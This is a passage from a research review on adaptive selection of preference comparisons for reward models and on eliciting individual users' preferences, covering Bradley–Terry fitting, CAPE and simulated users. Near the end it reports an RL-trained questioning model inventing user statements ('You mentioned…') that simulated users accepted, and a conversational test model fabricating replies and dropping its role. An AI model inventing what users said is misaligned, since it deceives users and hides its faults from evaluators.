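None of these studies of preference labels had people judge pairs as a program chose them. The human labels came from existing datasets, and the other labels came from AI judges or reward models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also uses a stand-in for the labeller and leaves human raters to future work. The studies report savings in labels, not working time. If close pairs take people 50 percent longer to judge, 1,000 of them take as long as 1,500 random pairs. A company could test whether selecting pairs saves money by spending the same amount on selected and random pairs, training a reward model on each set, and testing both models on new random pairs.

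### When the scores depend on the pairs

The likelihood argument for ignoring the selection rule assumes a correct model of the labellers. But Bradley–Terry gives every response to a prompt a single score, and real preferences may not fit any set of scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the model learns in that case. Let $q_k$ be the true share of labellers who prefer the first response in pair $k$, $p_k(r)$ the share that the scores $r$ predict, and $n_k$ how often the pair appears in the data. With enough labels, training finds the scores that minimize

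$$\sum_k n_k \left[ q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k(r)} + (1-q_k)\log\frac{1-q_k}{1-p_k(r)} \right]$$

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures mismatch and is zero when the prediction is exactly right. If Bradley–Terry is correct, some set of scores makes every bracket zero, however often each pair appears. Otherwise, the scores are a compromise that gives the most weight to the most frequent pairs.

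Suppose 100 labellers judge responses A, B and C. Forty rank them A, B, C, thirty rank them B, C, A, and thirty rank them C, A, B. Then 70 prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. Each labeller is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of three scores can reproduce them. The fitted scores depend on how often labellers compare A with C relative to each of the other pairs.

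| Comparisons of A with C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Equally many | 0.13 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Ten times as many | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

If two companies each start with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, both will rank A first and C last. Suppose one then uses a program that favours close pairs. It will mostly compare A with B and B with C, which keeps A on top. If the other uses a program that favours large gaps, it will mostly compare A with C, and C will overtake A once that pair is more than twice as common as each of the others. The companies would then train their language models to give opposite answers, although they asked the same people. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make each company more certain of its ranking.

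This differs from endogeneity bias because it doesn't depend on errors in early answers. A fixed questionnaire with the same proportions would give the same scores. In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues trained models on up to 131,072 comparisons. The predicted probabilities ended up wrong by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted Bradley–Terry and 6.6 points when they didn't, even though the scores in the second case were approaching the compromise that the formula predicts.

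The size of this effect is harder to judge with real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82 percent of the time. The models trained on two datasets that concentrate on safety were right only 74 and 75 percent of the time, partly because their pairs covered few of the differences that mattered in the test. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and labellers, and no program had selected the pairs adaptively. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of pairs can matter, but it doesn't measure how much adaptive selection changes the result.

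A company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which comparisons should count, such as random pairs of responses to the prompts its users send. It can then weight the labels to match that population, using the recorded selection probabilities. It could also fit separate scores for groups of labellers. In the example, each of the three groups has a consistent ranking, and the circle appears only when the company pools their labels.

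### Features and labellers that change

Product features, such as a laptop's weight, stay fixed during a conjoint survey, but a reward model learns its own features, and retraining changes them. Suppose two responses differ by 2 units on a feature and are equally likely to be preferred, so the expected information from the label is one unit. If retraining shrinks that difference to 0.5 on the same scale and the odds stay even, the label provides only about 0.06 units. The program can recalculate the information in its old labels because it still has the texts, but the company has already paid for those labels.

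Zhao and Jun avoid this by freezing the language model and training only the final weights. Shen and colleagues retrain a small network on top of fixed representations of the text, and they note that their method works only if the features are informative. Features learned from the first few hundred labels may be poor, so early selection is the least reliable, which is another reason to begin with random pairs. The pool also changes if the language model writes new responses after each update, whereas an item bank stays the same throughout a test.

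Disagreement between labellers causes a problem for uncertainty sampling that doesn't arise when testing one person's ability. If half the labellers prefer formal answers and half prefer informal ones, the odds for pairs that differ in formality stay near even however many labels the company buys, so uncertainty sampling keeps choosing them. With an ensemble, the models' predictions would eventually converge on 50 percent and the method would choose other pairs, but only repeat judgements by the same people would reveal the two opposite tastes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses data in which two experts who judged the same item disagreed 50.1 percent of the time.

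### Using the labels for another model

Companies often replace their language models, and they may want to train the new model on labels collected for the old one. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) calls a set of labels reusable if a model other than the one used to select it is likely to learn more from it than from a random set. Labels can fail this test when a program selects the pairs that one model is uncertain about. If that model can't judge code but its successor can, the program may collect thousands of labels on code that are of little use to the successor.

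*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) tested reuse by having several models each choose texts to label, then training the other models on the labeled texts. Those models did not consistently do better than with random data. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), however, found that reuse is generally reasonable between transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, though the benefit can disappear or reverse if two models learn in different ways. Both studies predate current reward models.

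The results of Melikidze and colleagues suggest that the best choice of pairs depends on how the labels will be used as well as on the model. Their large-gap labels worked for a separately trained reward model and for three methods of training a language model directly. Pairs with one response from a large model and one from a small model worked well with Direct Preference Optimization but much less well with the other two methods. A company that doesn't yet know how it will use its labels therefore has a reason to include a wide variety of pairs, and random selection is an easy way to get one.

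### Choosing which models to compare

Public rankings of language models also rely on paired comparisons, and a program can choose which two models answer the next prompt. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets out the mathematics, which is the same as for reward models except that each model has its own score. The vector $z$ then contains 1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, so the features can't shift. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) extends the choice to tasks as well as models.

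*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) presents a method for finding the best model for each kind of prompt instead of a single overall winner. The method compares the models whose relative quality is most uncertain for the current prompt. In simulations and on three existing sets of model comparisons, it identified the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. It also allows for circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The target scores count every pairing equally, however often the method chose it, and a correction step adjusts the estimates towards that target.

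The choice of labellers can also affect a ranking, though the effect may not show when only a few models are ranked. In *Whose Gold?*, two groups of labellers often disagreed about individual responses but ranked six models in the same order. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the order 86 percent of the time.

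## Asking one user adaptive questions

A physical therapist and a patient may both ask a chatbot how best to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomy and treatment protocols, while the patient wants a few simple instructions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why a single answer can't suit everyone. A reward model trained on pooled labels would favour a compromise. To give a better answer, the chatbot has to find out what this user wants, and it can ask only a few questions before the user loses patience.

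Asking one user adaptive questions is closer to conjoint analysis and CAT than to training a shared reward model, which doesn't require knowing any one labeller well. But a few answers alone are not enough. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on only one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. An adaptive test can use as few as 15 questions because its items were calibrated on earlier test-takers' answers. A chatbot company can likewise use its earlier users' answers to reduce the number it needs from a new user.

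### What one answer reveals about other preferences

Suppose earlier users have rated how much they want each of four features in an explanation, one of which is detail, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each feature has an average rating of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A new user rates detail at 5. If the ratings follow a normal distribution and the answer is exact, the estimate for any other feature moves by $2\rho$ points, where $\rho$ is its correlation with detail, and its standard deviation shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

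| Feature | Correlation with detail | Estimate before | Estimate after | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Worked examples | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Technical terms | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.87 |
| Humour | −0.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.95 |

The four variances initially total 4, and this question removes 1.70 of that, including 0.70 from features the program never asked about. If humour has a correlation of −0.4 with technical terms and none with worked examples, asking about humour first would remove only 1.25. A rule based only on each feature's own uncertainty would score both questions the same, because all four features start out equally uncertain.

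### Learning which preferences go together

Bose and colleagues apply this idea in CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), where "cold start" means that the program has no data about the user yet. CAPE first trains on complete profiles of earlier users. For each of the 15 criteria most relevant to a task, it fits a regression that predicts a user's rating from their ratings of the other 14. Each of those 14 supplies two inputs, one for whether the user has rated it and one for the rating. With a constant, each regression has 29 weights, which comes to about 12,000 for the roughly 400 criteria in the study.

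Write $z$ for the inputs filled in so far. The predicted rating for criterion $c$ has

$$\text{mean } \mu_c^\top z, \qquad \text{variance } z^\top \Sigma_c z + \sigma^2$$

where $\mu_c$ holds the learned weights, $\Sigma_c$ the uncertainty about them, and $\sigma^2$ the variation that the regression can't explain. One selection rule asks about the criterion with the largest variance. Another, information gain, asks the question that should most reduce the total variance of the other criteria. Each answer goes into $z$ and changes all the remaining predictions at once, without any retraining. After five questions, the program passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

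Bose and colleagues tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems that were not in the training data. GPT-4.1 also graded how well each response matched the user's true profile. The scores below are scaled so that a response written without information about the user gets 0 and the "oracle", a response written from the complete true profile, gets 100.

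| Method | Questions asked | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask useful questions | 5 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Same model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average user's preferences | 0 | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE reached 77 to 87 percent of the oracle's alignment, compared with 55 to 76 percent for reinforcement learning. But assuming that everyone has average preferences gave 72 to 82 percent, so CAPE's five questions added only 4 to 6 points. Reinforcement learning did worse than asking no questions in three of the four subjects. Its only feedback was one score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had helped. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions. Bose and colleagues suggest a cleaner comparison in which reinforcement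 learning would use CAPE's regressions and get a reward after every question.

Most of CAPE's gain came from the learned correlations. Users cared about only two to four criteria on average, so most questions asked about criteria that didn't matter to them. If three of the 15 criteria matter, five random questions miss all three 26 percent of the time. Without the correlations, performance stayed close to the average profile's however many questions the program asked. With them, five random questions closed 21 percent of the gap to the oracle, and five adaptive questions closed 24 percent. Adapting the questions therefore saved about one question in six. On the grader's five-point scale, random selection scored only 0.01 below the best adaptive rule, and in mathematics two of the four adaptive rules scored slightly below random selection.

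The simulated users were language models with a persona, a list of preferences and instructions to answer briefly. They came from *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by many of the same researchers. *PrefDisco* used language models to generate the personas and decide which criteria mattered for each problem. Three people checked those decisions in 20 scenarios and agreed with each other moderately well. CAPE therefore learned how preferences correlate in invented people. If real people's preferences are less strongly correlated, each answer will reveal less about a user's other preferences.

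### Weights on shared components

People often find it easier to choose between two responses than to rate how much detail they want. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore use pairwise choices and give each user $i$ a reward function of the form

$$r_i(x, y) = \lambda_i^\top \phi(x, y)$$

The components $\phi$ are the same for everyone and might measure formality or brevity. The weights $\lambda_i$ are specific to one user and are like partworths, except that the program also learns the features. Learning the components requires several people to judge the same pairs. Few public datasets include such judgments, so Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used language models to simulate different users.

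For a new user, the program fits the weights by logistic regression, then shows the pair whose predicted difference in score has the largest standard error. A penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so before the first answer the program predicts no preference. It uses the components from earlier users but not their typical weights, which hierarchical Bayes would also use. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises such methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses other users' data more directly, by averaging in scores based on the preferences of similar users, but it doesn't choose questions.

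With simulated users, 15 selected pairs worked as well as more than 40 random ones, a much larger reduction than CAPE's. One likely reason is that every CAPE question is directly about some criterion, whereas two randomly paired responses may hardly differ in ways that matter to the user.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, though their breakdown of the results covers 25. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which the program used to estimate their weights, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a version revised to suit them. Volunteers chose the revised version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77 percent). Some almost always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent. The components came from simulated users who differed on only seven attributes,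 so they may not have captured what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

This is encouraging, but every volunteer got adaptive questions, so the experiment can't show whether adaptation helped. Also, no one judged responses revised to suit somebody else, so some of the revisions may have been improvements that most people would like.

*PRISM-X* made a similar comparison with 530 real people who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. It trained one model to adapt to each person's ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. People preferred both to a generic model, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one. Tastes may have changed over the two years, and the original questions were not adaptive. Still, the result agrees with CAPE's finding that once a model reflects a varied population well, knowing the individual adds fairly little on average.

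### A language model's guess as the prior

When a product is new and there is no data from earlier customers, conjoint researchers rely on people's own ratings, a pretest or a vague prior. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) instead uses a language model to estimate each person's trade-offs before the first question.

Utilities have no natural unit, so the language model gives its guesses in money where possible. For a Swiss traveller, it might estimate that saving an hour is worth $V = 30$ francs. The program turns this into coefficients for the logit model:

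$$\beta_{\text{cost}} = -k \text{ per franc}, \qquad \beta_{\text{time}} = -k\,\frac{V}{60} \text{ per minute}$$

The constant $k$ controls how strongly the predicted choices favour the better option. A train that saves 20 minutes is then worth 10 francs more, so this traveller would probably refuse to pay 12 francs extra for it. The program places a normal distribution around these coefficients and updates it with Bayes' rule after each real choice.

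Arcanjo and colleagues tested their method on recorded choices by real people, and no program selected the questions. The choices came from six surveys and one set of London travel diaries, with 100 test users from each. Before it was given any of these choices, the method predicted 5 to 40 percentage points more of them correctly than an uninformed prior did. The largest gain was for London trips, where the method was right 62 percent of the time and the prior 22 percent. That gain slightly overstates how well the method did, because random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. A hierarchical Bayes model fitted to other Londoners' trips was right 78 percent of the time.

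The language model's guesses were as useful as surveying roughly 6 to 40 people, measured by log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence. They were only as useful as surveying at most about six people when measured by the share of correct predictions, except on a dataset about beer. For London trips, electric cars and beer, their advantage in accuracy over the uninformed prior disappeared after one observed choice. The method is therefore most useful for the first few users of a product with no survey data.

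On most datasets, the language model did almost as well without any information about the person. For credit cards, telling it the customer's age, gender and income lowered accuracy from 66 to 63 percent. Its accuracy came mainly from general knowledge of how people choose cars or trains. All seven datasets are public, so the model may also have been trained on findings based on them, and a new product would be a harder test.

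### Adaptive tests as conversations

Language models can also change how an adaptive program asks its questions. *TestAgent* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual item bank and selection rules but has a language model ask each question in conversation. The test-taker replies in their own words, and the model converts the reply into a score. If the reply is off-topic, contradictory or too vague to score, the program asks a similar question. It also follows up when an answer looks like a guess because it doesn't fit the current ability estimate, or when the test-taker answers confidently without giving reasons.

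Such follow-ups could correct the estimate for a strong student who misreads the first item. But a student with patchy knowledge also gives answers that don't fit the estimate, and so will get extra questions too.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on a personality test, a mental-health questionnaire and school mathematics. GPT-4 simulated the test-takers in the first two, and the mathematics data came from the practice logs of 1,940 students. On average, the conversational version needed 20 percent fewer questions to reach the same accuracy in estimating ability. Its gains in predicting other answers were small. After 20 mathematics questions, it predicted 69.4 percent of other answers correctly, compared with 68.5 percent for the same selection rule without conversation, and both figures varied by more than a point between runs.

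Fifty real volunteers tried this system and a traditional personality test, and they rated the conversation higher for accuracy, fluency, speed and interaction. These ratings show that people liked it, but a personality report can seem accurate without being so. Yu and colleagues also examined 50 failed conversations. In 34 percent of them the language model had made something up in a reply or summary, and in 28 percent it had stopped acting as an examiner, neither of which can happen with a fixed multiple-choice test.

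### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users answer all five questions, but a real person with back pain may give up and search elsewhere. If 5 percent of users left at each question, 23 percent would be gone before the chatbot gave its advice, which could easily outweigh a gain of 4 to 6 points in alignment. People in *PRISM-X* said they preferred being asked about their preferences to having a system infer them, but that doesn't show they would answer five questions every time.

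*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers never walked away, and they kept deliberating 75 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to one another, showed too little frustration, and made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were polite in 39 percent of their turns, compared with 20 percent for real users.

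A cooperative simulated user can hide serious faults in the model questioning it. In one of Bose and colleagues' experiments, a model trained by reinforcement learning began its questions with phrases such as "You mentioned", then cited a preference the user had never mentioned. The simulated user accepted these false claims, whereas a real user would probably have objected, so training never corrected the habit.

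Simulated users with a fixed list of preferences also can't change their minds, discover halfway through that they dislike long explanations, or exaggerate to get their way. GPT-4 simulating a job applicant has nothing to gain from faking a personality test. A researcher could program in boredom or lying, but the simulation would only reproduce the rates the researcher had assumed.

Simulations are still useful for finding errors cheaply and for rough comparisons. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can effectively replace people at low cost in multi-turn chatbot evaluations. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users ranked the four models in broadly the right order, but they predicted a person's judgements much less well than that person's own repeated judgements did. Personalization depends on individual judgements, so simulation alone is a poor way to study it.

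### People the prior does not fit

The user who rated detail at 5 might want no worked examples, which would be a true rating of 1. The average profile would have put worked examples at 3, which is 2 points too high. After the answer about detail, the program estimates 4.2, which is 3.2 points too high. The user's honest answer has made the response worse for them, even though the same inference helps most users.

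The program can recover by asking directly about worked examples, but how quickly it recovers depends on its confidence. Suppose answers have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the user answers 1.

| Prior belief about worked examples | Estimate after the answer |
|---|---|
| 4.2, standard deviation 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 4.2, standard deviation 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Same, with a 5 percent chance that the user is atypical | 1.4 |

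With the overconfident prior in the second row, it would take 14 such answers to bring the estimate below 2. The third row allows for an atypical user, whose rating is centered on 3 with a standard deviation of 1. An answer of 1 is so unlikely from a typical user that the program puts almost all the weight on the atypical case.

Language models tend to be overconfident here. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked a model for a plausible range for each trade-off, they had to widen the ranges by a factor of about 16 before the program learned from real choices as fast as it did with their standard prior. Even the standard prior can mislead. Compared with an uninformed prior, it improved log loss for American car buyers but slightly worsened it for Chinese buyers who answered the same survey, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

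Allowing for atypical users helps only if the program asks the right question, and it won't ask about a preference it already predicts with high confidence. It could use one of its five questions to ask about a criterion picked at random. CAPE's results suggest this would do little harm, since random questions did almost as well as adaptive ones. Bose and colleagues also recommend letting users correct the preferences a system has inferred about them, and warn that correlations learned from a population may carry social biases.

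A person's own history can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who wants technical terms while studying for a medical exam but plain language during her own medical emergency. They also tested 21 language models and found that 29 percent of attempts to personalize a response suited the user worse than a generic response. An average score can hide such cases, so a company should also count the users who would have been better off if it had asked them nothing.
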